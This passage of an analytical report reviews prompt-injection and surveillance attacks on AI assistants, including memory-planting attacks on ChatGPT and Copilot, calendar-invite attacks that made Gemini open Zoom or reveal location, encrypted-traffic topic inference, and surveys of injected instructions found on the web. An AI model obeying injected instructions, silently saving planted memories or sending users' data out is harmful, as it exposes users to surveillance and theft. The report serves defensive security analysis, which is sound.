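Microsoft accepted the reports of the Copilot flaws, assigned CVE numbers and changed its service, which is good evidence that the thefts were possible. That evidence is unlikely to get much better, because outside researchers can no longer test the attacks. With ordinary software they could install the old version and try, but Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the vulnerable version became unavailable when Microsoft fixed it. Reddy and Gujral could therefore only analyse what others had published.

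A demonstration does not show how often an attack succeeds. It may follow one attempt or ten thousand, and researchers seldom publish the attempts that failed. Cato's automated testers analysed refusals, so they evidently met some, but Antipov's account does not include the number. These cases also do not show how many real mailboxes contain hostile instructions. A company cannot use them to estimate its chance of losing data this year, but it can use them to see which parts of its own system deserve attention.

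Most of those who found the flaws also had a commercial interest in them. Ravia recommends a product from Aim as protection, Cato sells AI security, Varonis sells data security, and Brave competes with Comet. Readers can still trust that the attacks worked, since the vendors would hardly have fixed flaws that did not exist, but there is reason to be careful with the larger claims about them. For example, Ravia writes that EchoLeak completely compromised the "integrity" of Copilot's data. In security, integrity means that nobody has altered the data, and EchoLeak only read it.

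Press coverage can exaggerate further. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) has a headline that calls ReLeak a "campaign" to steal data from victims, as if criminals were running it, but no victims are known. The introduction to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) is instead too reassuring. It has Microsoft saying that no customers were affected, whereas the article itself reports only that Cato knows of none.

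The difference matters because these attacks leave few signs that a victim would notice. Cato can report only on its own customers and what others have told it. Microsoft runs the service and could search its records for requests that fit the attacks, so its assurance about EchoLeak and its notice on SearchLeak are stronger evidence. It has not published how it checked in either case.

### The same pattern a year after EchoLeak

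Faisal reports that Cato concluded from ReLeak that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The attacks give this some support. More than a year after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, an unopened email from a stranger could still direct Copilot, and Microsoft's protection against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks. The fix had evidently blocked the route Aim had used to send data out, but had not stopped injected instructions from reaching Copilot. Willison had seen other vendors take the same approach, which requires them to secure every new function that can contact another computer. Two of ReLeak's three routes relied on Copilot's ability to create files and run code.

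The route through Bing is the most damaging detail for Microsoft. Its notice on SearchLeak, dated 4 June 2026, described the problem as fully mitigated, but one of the ReLeak flaws that Cato began reporting on 29 July again used Bing to take data out through an image. Microsoft may have repaired only the way Copilot handled links and unfinished answers, or it may have closed one Bing feature and left another open; which of these happened is unclear from the published accounts. Either way, an approved service could still pass data to an outsider.

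Successful attacks in both years do not show that Copilot was as easy to attack in 2026 as in 2025. Showing that would require running the same set of attacks against both versions and counting how many succeeded. Cato's specialists had another year of experience and AI agents that could keep trying, so they may have found later attacks that were much harder to find. The later attacks may equally have been easier to find, because Copilot could do more. Microsoft's classifier might also stop nearly all hostile mail from less skilled attackers but still fail against a team that studies what it blocks.

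The Next Web overstates the trend when it counts three disclosures in six months, each defeating protections that the previous fix should have established. The three are EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft patched in January 2026. Aim published EchoLeak a full year before SearchLeak. The attacks also did not all use the same entry point, so a fix for one would not necessarily have stopped the next.

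The cases also do not show that Copilot is less safe than its rivals. Researchers have good reason to focus on it because so many companies use it, and one team found both EchoLeak and ReLeak. A vendor with no published flaws may have better protections, or may have attracted less attention.

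## Demonstrations on live products: continuing surveillance of a user

The attacks on Copilot and Comet stole what the assistant could retrieve during one conversation. To see what the victim writes later, an attacker needs access that lasts beyond that conversation. Security researchers have gained it through the assistant's persistent memory, where a planted note can affect every later conversation. Others have used an assistant to reach the camera on its user's phone, and a separate line of research infers what people ask an assistant from their encrypted traffic, without manipulating the assistant itself.

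### Planted memories in ChatGPT

OpenAI added persistent memory to ChatGPT in 2024, and by June of that year the security researcher Johann Rehberger had used it to build a form of spyware. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack on the Mac app. When the user asked ChatGPT to read a web page containing hostile instructions, ChatGPT followed them by saving a new memory. The app loaded this memory into each new conversation, so the user had to open the page only once for ChatGPT to keep sending the user's messages and its own replies to a server Rehberger controlled. Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* describes the result as a verbatim copy of all input and output.

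The data left when the app loaded an image in ChatGPT's reply from the outside server. Aim Labs later used the same kind of method in EchoLeak. Rehberger had reported this method to OpenAI in April 2023. That December OpenAI added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but the check ran in the user's app, and only the web version had it. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and the Mac and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024 had the same gap. Memory made the gap much more serious because the attacker no longer lost access when the conversation ended.

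OpenAI had closed Rehberger's earlier report about planted memories as a matter of model safety. It fixed the Mac app in September 2024. The update blocked the image route, but a web page or document could still add memories. Rehberger also warned on Embrace The Red that the address check let some information through. He advised users to review their saved memories regularly and delete suspicious ones, or to switch to temporary chats, which don't use saved memories.

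A planted memory can do harm even if no data is stolen. It can make the assistant give the user false information in later conversations, and companies have planted memories to promote their own products. To steal data, though, an attacker now needed another way to send it out.

Zvika Babo of the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT in September 2025. By then ChatGPT could read accounts such as Gmail and Google Drive through connectors, and OpenAI had added protections. ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as it received them, so it could not add private data to them. OpenAI also tried to stop ChatGPT from using connectors and memory in the same conversation, and from opening an attacker's address saved in memory. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, Babo got past all of these protections.

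In the test most relevant to surveillance, the user gave ChatGPT a file from the attacker, and ChatGPT saved two standing instructions from it. One made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's task before answering any message. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned, so ChatGPT built up a record of the user's private life in addition to leaking conversations. In another test, Babo altered a stored medical history, and ChatGPT gave harmful advice based on it.

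SpAIware relied on the user's app to load an image, whereas in ZombieAgent, OpenAI's servers contacted the attacker directly. In its press release, Radware (2026) points out that a company's security software would record nothing, because the stolen data never crossed the company's network or an employee's computer.

Other parts of the release overstate the evidence. It presents ZombieAgent as a zero-click attack that also persists, but Babo showed these properties in separate tests. An unopened email was enough for a single theft, while the persistent version needed the user to share a file. The release also quotes a Radware executive as saying that attackers are "already exploiting" this blind spot, but gives no example. Radware's legal notice at the end classes that sentence as a forward-looking statement, even though it describes something already happening.

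The evidence for the attack is better. Bugcrowd, the company that received the report for OpenAI, reproduced the attack within four days. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version but does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, an aggregator's summary, reports that OpenAI restricted ChatGPT from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. If that was the whole change, OpenAI had again blocked a way to send data out but left outsiders able to write to memory.

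### Copilot's memory

In August 2026, the Varonis researchers who had found SearchLeak reported three flaws in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant (*CoSnitch*, 2026). In the first, as in SearchLeak, a link ran the attacker's request as soon as the victim opened it. The second let Copilot send what it found to an outside server by fetching a web address. In one test, Copilot sent out the sender's address from the latest email in a connected Gmail account. In another, it retrieved a message that contained a password.

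The remaining flaw let a web page plant an instruction in Copilot's memory. When the user asked Copilot to summarise the page, Copilot saved the instruction and returned a normal summary. Copilot's memories had no expiry date. People who suspect an intruder usually change their password and sign out of their other devices, but neither step removed the planted memory. The user had to find it in the memory settings and delete it. Varonis adds that saving the memory created no log entry that ordinary security software would flag.

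CoSnitch is weaker evidence of surveillance than SpAIware or ZombieAgent. Varonis showed that a web page could write to Copilot's memory, and that a memory could change Copilot's later answers. In the published example, Copilot told the user that a known software flaw posed no risk. Varonis also claims that a planted memory could make Copilot forward its answers to an outsider, but describes no test in which this happened. It demonstrated data theft separately, using the link. Copilot had both weaknesses at the same time, so a combined attack was plausible. Such an attack would have resembled Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT two years earlier.

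Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives the identifier CVE-2026-24301 and reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers. The United Nations University gives a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

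### How often a planted memory takes hold

None of these demonstrations shows how reliably an attacker could plant a memory. Two controlled tests from July 2026, on assistants that the researchers ran themselves, give some idea. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent hostile emails to five assistant designs running on four models. About 98% of the hostile content reached memory, and about 60% later affected what the assistant did. Assistants of this kind tend to save every interaction, which makes the first figure less surprising and the second a better measure of the danger.

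One of their examples needs no continuing instructions. The attacker sends an email giving a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant saves it. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. This could continue for months, and the user would see only that the colleague had stopped replying. Torres and colleagues also tested limiting what the assistant may save and checking memories as it retrieves them. In their tests, these measures together cut the success rate sharply with little loss of usefulness.

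In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the assistant saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and acted on it in a later conversation. Attacks using a single email met all three conditions in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw, a long-running personal assistant, running GPT-5.4. The rate was 71.4% on an assistant built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

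The requirement about the reply matters because a model's reply tends to describe what it has just done, which gives the user a chance to object. An assistant that checks mail in the background gives the user less chance to object, since it may send a notification only when something urgent arrives. These percentages should not be applied to ChatGPT or Copilot, whose vendors set their own rules for saving memories. They also cover many kinds of changed behaviour, so they are not rates of data theft.

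### From a calendar invitation to the camera

An attack through an assistant's memory can reveal only what passes through the assistant, but Nassi and his colleagues used Gemini to reach both the phone running it and connected home devices. The attacker used the victim's email address to send a meeting invitation with hostile instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, Google Calendar may add an invitation before the recipient responds. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the title along with the others and then took an action the user had not requested.

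Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from people they know. Nassi and colleagues expect many to leave the permissive setting on, partly because Google warns that the stricter one may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. The stricter setting also gives no protection against someone the user knows. The researchers give the example of a boss or spouse who wants to find out where the victim is.

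They list 14 scenarios across Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant:

- Gemini gives the user offensive text, spam, a phishing link or disinformation (four scenarios).
- It deletes or adds calendar events.
- It opens the windows, turns on the boiler, or switches the lights in the user's home (three scenarios).
- It downloads a file to the phone.
- It reveals the user's location, streams live video of the user, or sends out meetings or emails (four scenarios).
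- It helps a worm spread to the user's contacts.

The researchers describe tests of only 11 of the 14 scenarios they count as demonstrations. They took the disinformation scenario from earlier work in which Rehberger planted a memory in Gemini. They inferred phishing from their spam test and the worm from their email test.

The location and video tests ran on Android phones, where Gemini can open other apps. In the video test, Gemini opened Zoom and joined a meeting the researchers controlled, which gave them live video of the user. In the location test, it opened the researchers' website in the phone's browser, and they estimated the phone's location from the IP address the site recorded. The browser also leaked the titles of six meetings and, in another test, the subject line of an email. The home devices matter less for surveillance, but the researchers rated opening a window as a critical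 privacy risk because somebody outside could then photograph the user at home.

These attacks gave deeper access than the memory attacks, but for a shorter time, because the hostile instructions affected one conversation with Gemini. The invitation stayed in the calendar, so Gemini might read it again the next time the user asked about that week, but the researchers did not test this over several days or combine the camera attack with a planted memory. A user would have a fair chance of noticing Zoom open on the phone, unlike an invisible image.

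#### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and his colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a car industry standard for cyber threats. They rated each attack's impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the worst of the four ratings. They scored each attack's likelihood from 0 to 3 on six factors and averaged the scores. Then they used a table to convert impact and likelihood into a risk level.

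The video attack scored 3 for equipment, because a laptop is enough, and 2 for expertise, because the attacker needs ordinary computing skills. It scored 3 for opportunity, because an attacker can try at any time, and 2 for knowledge, because the attacker must have the victim's email address. Preparation takes less than a day, which scored 3, and the victim only has to ask a common question, which scored 2. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Live video has a "critical" impact on privacy, so the overall risk was "critical".

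"Likely" here means that an attack is easy to prepare and carry out, which is what all six factors measure. They don't measure how often Gemini follows the instructions or how many people want to attack a given user. The rating therefore supports the claim that an ordinary person could have done this, but it doesn't predict how many users would have become victims.

The researchers report that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, but their list puts ten of 14, or 71%, at those levels. The published figure would fit 11 of 15, perhaps because they tested video through both an invitation and an email. The overall result is fairly robust, since the same ten would still rate "high" or above if every attack were only "likely".

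Their estimate of the risk that would remain after repairs is much more fragile. It assumes that an assistant has the defences they recommend, such as keeping its tools' contexts apart and asking for confirmation before it acts on outside data. It also assumes that an attacker would then need an AI expert, a cluster of specialised processors and several months. These requirements lower the average to 1.17, just under the cut-off of 1.2 for "unlikely", and no attack rates above "medium". One more point on any factor would return live video and email theft to "high". The researchers did not test whether attackers would need so much, and Cato's success with AI agents against Copilot suggests that expertise has since become easier to obtain.

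#### Google's response

Nassi and his colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop and deploy defences. It expanded its requests for user approval to cover risky actions that involve private data, other apps or connected devices. It also tightened its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect hostile instructions. Google reran the original attacks with many variations and said the defences had held, but gave no success rates.

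The approval requests are the most relevant change for attacks on the camera and the home. A user who asks about tomorrow's meetings and then sees a request to open Zoom has good reason to refuse. Google described the attacks as "theoretical" in its statement, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' videos of them working on real accounts.

### Inferring topics from encrypted traffic

In traffic analysis, the attacker can see the user's encrypted traffic but cannot read it. The attacker could be an internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same Wi-Fi network. Unlike the attacks above, traffic analysis does not depend on an assistant following someone else's instructions, so protections against prompt injection do not affect it.

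The method works because many assistants stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has produced it. Encryption hides the words but not their length:

size of encrypted message = size of original text + a constant

An observer therefore sees a long series of message sizes and the time between messages. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues used the sizes to reconstruct the text of answers. They recovered 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet services company, responded by adding random text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length.

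McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried a less ambitious attack that also worked on some services that send several words at a time. The two Microsoft researchers tried only to detect whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models from major providers, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded the sizes and timings of the encrypted answers and trained classifiers to pick out the target topic, keeping 20 of the 100 versions aside for testing.

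McDonald and Bar Or measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table shows 17 above 97% and only 12 clearly above 98%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models. For most models, message sizes revealed much more than timings.

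#### The problem of false alarms

Target questions made up nearly half of the data that McDonald and Bar Or collected. In real traffic such questions would be rare, and a classifier with a small error rate can then raise far more false alarms than correct ones. The researchers therefore projected their results to a setting with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that every conversation an observer flagged would be on the target topic (100% precision), but that the observer would catch at most 20% of the target conversations (recall).

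The projection is less reliable than it sounds because it is based on a test set of only about 2,300 ordinary questions, a fifth of the total. A score of 100% means that the classifier made no mistakes among them. One mistake would be a rate of about four in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that catches half of the target conversations would produce about four false alarms and, on average, half a correct flag for every 10,000 ordinary conversations and one target. Its precision would be 10.5%, the same figure the table gives for four of the models at 50% recall. A single mistake can therefore separate a perfect score from a classifier whose flags are usually wrong, and a test of this size cannot show which one an observer would get.

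Precision fell just as suddenly for Claude 3 Haiku, from 100% to 2.3% when recall rose from 5% to 10%. For GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, precision was only 1.1% even at 5% recall, so about 99 of every 100 people flagged would have asked about something else.

The researchers acknowledge that real traffic may differ from their data and advise a conservative reading. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post for a wider audience, includes a similar caveat, but also states that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive topics. The experiment does not establish that for a whole population. It better supports a concern about people already under suspicion, because an observer can watch many of one person's conversations, and repeated flags are better evidence than one. More training data also improved the classifiers, and a government could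 collect far more than two researchers did. False alarms may not deter a government that is willing to question innocent people.

#### What the vendors changed

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. By then OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had deployed defences. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, much as Cloudflare had done, and Mistral made a similar change. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

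The researchers tested three defences:

| Defence | Model tested | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each piece | GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Answers sent five tokens at a time | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Less smooth display |
| Fake messages mixed in | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

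Microsoft judges that its defence leaves no practical risk, though these reductions look small. The false-alarm problem makes this judgement more reasonable, because a slightly worse classifier can become useless when the topic is rare. The classifier had scored 90.1% for GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers without any added text, and almost all its flags were already wrong. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini for the comparison because the defences were less effective on it. For most of the other models they tested, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk. The researchers still expect attackers to improve, and recommend that worried users avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN (a service that sends traffic through an encrypted connection to another network) or turn off streaming where they can.

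Later work confirms that traffic patterns reveal information about users' requests but does not settle whether the vendors' defences hold. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 interactions with ten models. Their classifier identified which of six kinds of request a user had made with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing. But they ran the models on their own server, so they did not test the protections on ChatGPT or Copilot. The six categories were tasks such as summarising or writing code, which are less revealing than a medical or political topic. Every request in the test also belonged to one of the six categories, which a real observer could not assume.

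### Duration, visibility and access

| Attack | Access the attacker needed | What the attacker obtained | Duration | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | The user opens a hostile page once | Both sides of later conversations | Until the user deletes the memory or the vendor blocks the exit | An entry in the memory settings |
| ZombieAgent, lasting version | The user shares a hostile file once | Later conversations and sensitive details | Until the user deletes the memory or the vendor blocks the exit | An entry in the memory settings |
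| CoSnitch, memory flaw | The user asks for a summary of a hostile page | Influence over later answers; no lasting theft shown | Until the user deletes the memory | An entry in the memory settings |
| Gemini calendar attack | The victim's email address | Location, live video, meeting titles, an email subject | One conversation in the tests | An app or browser opening on the phone |
| Whisper Leak | A view of the user's network traffic | Whether a conversation was on a chosen topic | As long as the observer can see the traffic | Nothing |

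Planted memories offer the best combination of duration and detail, because an attacker who succeeds once keeps receiving the user's own words. But the vendor can end this access for every user at once, as OpenAI did when it repaired ZombieAgent. Traffic analysis is more durable, because a vendor can only make it less accurate. Someone watching a café's network loses the user when they leave, but an internet provider sees traffic from the same home for years.

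The memory attacks left evidence the user could find, although few people would look for it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an assistant's stored notes grow over days and weeks until checking them by hand becomes impractical, and some products keep them in databases that ordinary users cannot easily read. Even a careful user might not recognise a false address for a colleague as hostile. In the Gemini attack, the warning appeared on the screen only as the camera was already starting.

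Anyone who could send the target an invitation or persuade them to open a page, such as a former partner, could have tried the attacks on Gemini and ChatGPT without special equipment. Traffic analysis requires the ability to observe network traffic, but an internet provider or a government may be able to do this for millions of users at once without sending them anything. It would learn far less about each person, and many of the people it flagged for discussing a rare topic would probably not have discussed it.

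## Observation: attacks found outside the laboratory

The researchers behind these demonstrations attacked their own accounts. Investigators looking for attacks on other people's assistants have mainly searched the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems. They have found thousands, but very few were written to obtain private data. People have lost data through AI products in real use, but the known large cases relied on access that somebody had already granted, not on misleading a model.

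### Google's search of public web pages

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. A text search alone would have been misleading, because most pages that contain injected instructions are articles about prompt injection. Google therefore searched for common phrases, then used Gemini to judge the intent of each candidate and whether the text looked out of place on its page, and finally had people review the results.

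Most of what remained fell into six groups:

- Pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone.
- Guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include more context.
- Promotion, which asked assistants to recommend one business over others.
- Deterrence, meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to send them to a page that never finished loading.
- Data theft.
- Destruction, such as deleting the files on a user's computer.

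Google classed only the last two groups as malicious. According to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*, some theft attempts asked for credentials and IP addresses to be sent to an email address. Google found few theft attempts, and the example it published came from a site owner who was experimenting. The company saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

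Google reported a 32% rise in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026. It does not give the number of cases, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The snapshots vary in size, and Google does not state whether it adjusted for this. Google expects attacks to become more common and more skilled, because assistants can now do more and attackers can use AI to automate their attacks. This forecast is reasonable, but one change over three months is weak evidence of a trend.

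The attacks found may seem unsophisticated partly because of the search method. Searching for well-known phrases mostly finds people who use them, and a careful attacker would avoid them. The search method does less to explain the absence of published attack methods, since investigators know what those attacks look like.

A larger limitation is that Google searched Common Crawl, which skips sites that require a login or refuse automated visitors, including most social media, which Google plans to study separately. Common Crawl also cannot include email, private documents or calendar invitations, because these are not on the public web. Yet EchoLeak, ReLeak and the attack on Gemini all used email or invitations. An attacker can choose whom to email but, after putting instructions on a web page, usually has to wait for someone's assistant to read them.

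### How many pages, and what they ask for

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google left out. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, which is about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, for a total of 15,387.

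| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Prevent reuse of content or personal details | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some instructions had several purposes. Of the 13 aimed at extracting data, nine were meant to make a model reveal its operator's instructions and four to make it reveal other secrets. Website owners themselves had placed about 80% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample, so most of this activity looks like a dispute between them and the companies that collect their content.

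Khodayari and his colleagues also tested whether these instructions worked. They gave 13 models 100 pages in four formats, each page with a different injected instruction, and asked for a summary. The models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models followed it in five of 800, or 0.6%. The experiment measured only whether the summary changed, so it does not show how often an assistant with access to mail would have sent anything out.

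Based on these numbers, an assistant that reads 100 randomly chosen pages a day for a year would have roughly a 26% chance of meeting at least one page with an injected instruction, almost certainly a harmless one. Most people's exposure is probably lower, because Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular sites. The estimate does not apply to someone an attacker has targeted, since the attacker can send that person a link.

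The researchers describe their count as a lower bound. Their method could miss instructions that are disguised, written in other languages or placed inside images. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI visitors and give everyone else, including Common Crawl, an ordinary page.

They also checked older copies of the same pages, and 66% of those with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. Much of this material is therefore old, but the check cannot show how fast the practice has grown, because it left out pages whose owners had removed an injection before October 2025.

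### Cases from security companies

Two security companies have published individual cases from their own monitoring. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. The report describes 12 cases and identifies 22 techniques for writing or hiding instructions. Across everything the group detected, the most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). The report does not give the total behind these percentages.

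Only one of the 12 cases sought sensitive information, through a visible request for a company's contact data in the footer of a personal website. Unit 42 rates severity by the author's intent, regardless of the chance of success, so it gave this request its highest rating, "critical". Under this system, a joke about deleting a database can rank above a competent attempt at fraud.

The most determined attack was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. Whoever made it evidently had a criminal purpose, but the target was a moderation system, not anyone's private data. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad reviewer.

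Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using prompt injection as a weapon, but acknowledges that earlier real-world cases were mostly low-impact. Its evidence shows that people publish hostile instructions on live sites, but not that those instructions harmed anyone.

Forcepoint published ten cases in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* on 22 April 2026, the same week as Google's results. Two were attempts to obtain money, and two were attempts to make an AI refuse to respond. The other six each had a different aim: to delete files, open an administration page, redirect visitors, promote a consultant, manipulate output, or steal an API key (a password that programs use). The text in the API key case mentions a "flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may have been part of a puzzle.

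Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action, but he documents no assistant taking such an action and no victim. He also argues that similar text across sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues did find that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions they found. But people also copy jokes and code from one another, so shared wording is weak evidence of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

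Adding Unit 42's and Forcepoint's counts together would double-count at least one site, which asked AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. Both companies sell protection against these attacks.

### Companies that plant memories

The best evidence that people outside security research use persistent injection comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products. The companies came from 14 industries, including health, finance and law.

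The prompts usually sat behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. When a user clicked it, an assistant opened with a request already filled in. The request asked for the summary but also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. SearchLeak used a similar kind of link, but to extract data. Website owners needed no special skill because free tools could generate the buttons.

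All 31 were real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft's figures count attempts, and it did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction to memory. The effect varied between products and over time, and in several cases Microsoft's researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

Even so, these companies were using the first step of the surveillance attacks on ChatGPT, writing to the assistant's memory, against ordinary users. A planted preference for one accounting firm does far less harm than an instruction to copy conversations, and it sends no data out. But both depend on an outsider writing to a memory that its owner seldom checks. Microsoft notes that users who suspected something would not know how to check or correct it.

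### Data theft without injection

#### A dishonest email tool

In September 2025 the security company Koi found a tool that secretly copied its users' email. The tool, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service. Its developer had taken code from Postmark's genuine tool and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark confirmed it had no connection with the package.

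The tool's first 15 versions worked as expected. The next contained one extra line, which added the developer's address as a hidden recipient of every message. The assistant did what its user asked, while the tool secretly copied the messages to the developer. The model's context window contained nothing hostile, so even a model that never followed an outsider's instructions would have leaked the same mail.

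ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. That left only two days for developers to come to trust the tool in their daily work, as Koi says they had. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a public record of malicious software, listed the package on 26 September.

The number of victims is uncertain. Koi estimated that 300 organisations were affected, assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a separate organisation. At 10 to 50 emails a day from each, that would mean 3,000 to 15,000 stolen messages a day. Koi calls this a guess. The real number could be much lower, because Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643 and one organisation may download a package many times.

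The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies kept sending him mail until their users removed them. The tool needed permission to send email to work, but it didn't need the ability to add recipients without the user's knowledge. A mail service could have blocked this by checking each recipient against the ones the user had approved. Companies could also find the extra address by checking their mail logs.

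#### Stolen chatbot credentials

In August 2025 intruders used credentials from an AI chatbot to take data from the customer records of hundreds of companies. The chatbot, Salesloft's Drift, talks to visitors on company websites and sends details of possible customers to Salesforce, a service that stores sales and support records. To do this, Drift held tokens, digital keys that let one service use another without a password.

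The intruders had entered Salesloft's development platform between March and June and stolen the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruders exported large amounts of data about accounts, users, sales and support cases, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

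At first the investigators thought only the connection to Salesforce was affected. On 28 August they warned customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The intruders had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that they also held tokens for many other services, including Slack, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI.

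The attackers did not have to deceive the chatbot or even talk to it. The damage was widespread because one supplier had standing access to many customers' records. A chatbot that collects sales enquiries has little obvious need to export thousands of support cases, so narrower permissions would probably have reduced the loss. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's access tokens for Salesforce on 20 August.

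Such misuse is hard to notice because the intruder uses access that the system already allows. Joshua Wright of the company Counter Hack, quoted by Krebs on Security, calls the wider problem "authorization sprawl". In this case the intruders deleted some traces of their queries, but the underlying logs survived. Investigators could tell customers what to search for, and customers could then find out what they had lost.

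#### Extensions that collected conversations

The third case came closest to mass surveillance of what people tell AI assistants. In December 2025 Koi reported that eight browser extensions from one publisher had been collecting users' AI conversations. The largest, Urban VPN Proxy, had six million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Microsoft Edge. Together the eight had just over eight million users. Most carried a "Featured" badge from their browser's official store.

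The extensions collected conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and four other assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations* reports that collection began with a version released on 9 July 2025. Browsers usually update extensions automatically, so people who had already installed a privacy tool received the new function without choosing it. The Decoder found that collection continued when the VPN was off and stopped only when the user removed the extension.

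The conversations went to the servers of the publisher, which is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker (a company that trades in personal information). Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) notes that the publisher had technically disclosed the collection, although few users would knowingly have agreed to it. The disclosure makes this case less clearly a crime than the other two, but it made little difference to what users lost.

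The stores listed eight million users for the extensions, though some of them may never have used an AI assistant. The extensions could obtain much the same material as Rehberger's SpAIware, and for months, from people who had not visited a hostile page. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, because an extension can read a conversation in the browser, where it is no longer encrypted.

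### Has anyone been monitored through an injected assistant?

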